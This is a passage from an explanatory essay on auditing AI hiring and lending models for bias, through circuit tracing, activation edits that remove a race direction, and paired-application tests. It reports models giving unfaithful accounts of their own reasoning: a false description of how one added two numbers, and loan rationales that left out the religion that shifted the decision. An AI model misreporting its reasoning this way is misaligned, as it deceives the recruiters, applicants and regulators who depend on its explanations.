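3. calculate how strongly each feature affects later features and the next word, and discard the weak links;
4. suppress or strengthen a feature in the model and check that the output changes as the resulting diagram predicts.

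Barez and colleagues report that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, some features represented rough sums, such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, while others calculated more exactly. When researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. This explanation sounded reasonable, but tracing the circuit showed that it was false.

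A circuit of this kind explains one word of output for one input text. Orgad, Barez and colleagues note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that many studies stop at a single word, although people use language models to write whole passages. Much of the research also uses small models and simplified tasks. A 200-word assessment requires at least 200 predictions. Researchers could trace only the prediction that produced the score of 61, but that prediction depends partly on the text the model wrote before it, so they would have to explain that text too.

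The results of internal analysis also have to be explained in terms a recruiter can use. Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of what current methods provide, which would not help a recruiter decide whether to overrule a score. Most methods require the model's weights. If the model is closed, neither the employer nor the vendor can use those methods, and an applicant would depend for the analysis on a developer that has never dealt with her.

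A regulator might want to verify a broader claim, such as that a model never uses ethnicity when it ranks applicants. Tracing circuits for a hundred applicants could reveal that the model used ethnicity in some cases, but it could not establish that the model never does, because the next CV might signal ethnicity through a club or a language that none of the hundred mentioned. Orgad and colleagues call it "largely unsolved" whether internal analysis can support credible claims that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism. They say the problem remains even when a model's weights are public, so forcing developers to open their models would not be enough.

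Researchers have had more success with a narrower task, removing the influence of a particular characteristic. Karvonen and Marks compared a model's average activations for texts about Black and white people and found the direction in which the two averages differed. They then edited the activations while the model was assessing CVs. For one characteristic, the edit is:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

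Here v is the list of activations at one point in the model, u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If the averages are 4 and 2, b is 3. For a CV that measures 4.5 along u, the edit subtracts 4.5 − 3 = 1.5, which leaves it at 3. Every other CV also ends up at 3, so later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish applicants.

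The edit usually reduced the differences in interview rates to under 1 percent and always to under 2.5 percent. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points. The researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented scenarios, but the edit also worked when an applicant's college affiliation was the only clue to their race. This is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college.

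A regulator could use such an experiment to check whether race affects a model's decisions, if the developer cooperated. The edit covers only characteristics that someone has looked for, and Karvonen and Marks did not cover age or disability. It also doesn't explain why any applicant was rejected. A developer could score the payroll applicant's CV with and without the edit to see whether her gender had mattered, but the applicant could not check the result.

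### Changing the application and comparing the results

An employer or vendor can test a ranking system without seeing inside the model. The tester changes one detail of an application, such as the name or the school, and submits both versions. Over many applications, the effect of the change is:

effect = share accepted with the change − share accepted without it

Suppose a tester submits each of 1,000 applications twice, once under a woman's name and once under a man's. If the model accepts 60 of them only under the woman's name and 20 only under the man's, the effect is (60 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or 4 percentage points in favour of women.

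The setting of such a test can change its result. When Karvonen and Marks used simple instructions with a warning against bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. They then kept the warning but added realistic details, such as a real company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent, in favour of Black and female candidates. Deleting names was not enough to prevent this gap, because some models also favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group of a historically Black college. A vendor's system could therefore pass an honestly run test before sale and still show bias once an employer adds its own instructions.

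Testers also have to guess which details matter. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the guesswork by having a language model read some applications and propose details to vary. They tested seven models on hiring, lending and university admissions. They reported a detail if it clearly shifted decisions and the models cited it as a reason in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. One model favoured Spanish speakers, although the job description did not ask for Spanish.

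One of their loan examples shows how a model's stated reasons can change to fit its decision. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two applications with identical finances, one of which contained an extra sentence about religion. It rejected one on the stated grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation listed religion as a factor. A recruiter who saw only one such explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

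Tests of gender bias have produced conflicting results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit with over 24,000 pairs of applications per model, found that the older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. But *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 CVs, and all five gave the male versions higher estimates, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent on average.

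Part of the salary gap arose because the researchers had described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". When both versions used the same wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. The studies used different CVs and mostly different models, so they do not necessarily conflict. A model could favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less, and a vendor that tested only interview rates would miss the difference in pay.

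An average can also hide changes that matter to individuals. If the model in the invented test had accepted 40 applicants only under a woman's name and another 40 only under a man's, the average effect would be zero, but the name would have changed 80 decisions. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found a similar pattern in CV summaries written by language models. The name changed how favourably a model described the same content, without consistently helping or harming any group, and standard fairness audits are not designed to detect this. Some of the variation may be chance, because a model can give different answers to identical requests, so Keita and colleagues repeated some requests to measure how much the answers varied when the name stayed the same.

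Despite these limits, behavioural tests are the best of the three kinds of evidence for a regulator, because it can repeat them without relying on the developer's account of its model. The regulator would have to use the employer's real instructions and test again after each update. A shift in decisions is not always unlawful, since an employer may have a good reason to prefer, for example, Spanish speakers. Recruiters could use the results to decide which scores to treat with caution, such as those of applicants from a school the system tends to undervalue.

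The employer can use the same kind of test to check a stated reason. It could add experience with large payroll systems to the rejected applicant's CV and submit the CV several times. If the score stays near 61, the lack of that experience probably did not cause the rejection. If changing only the name of her school raises the score to 78, she has a much stronger basis for contesting the decision than the model's note. But she cannot run this test herself, and the employer can run it reliably only if it has kept the original instructions and the developer still offers the same version of the model.
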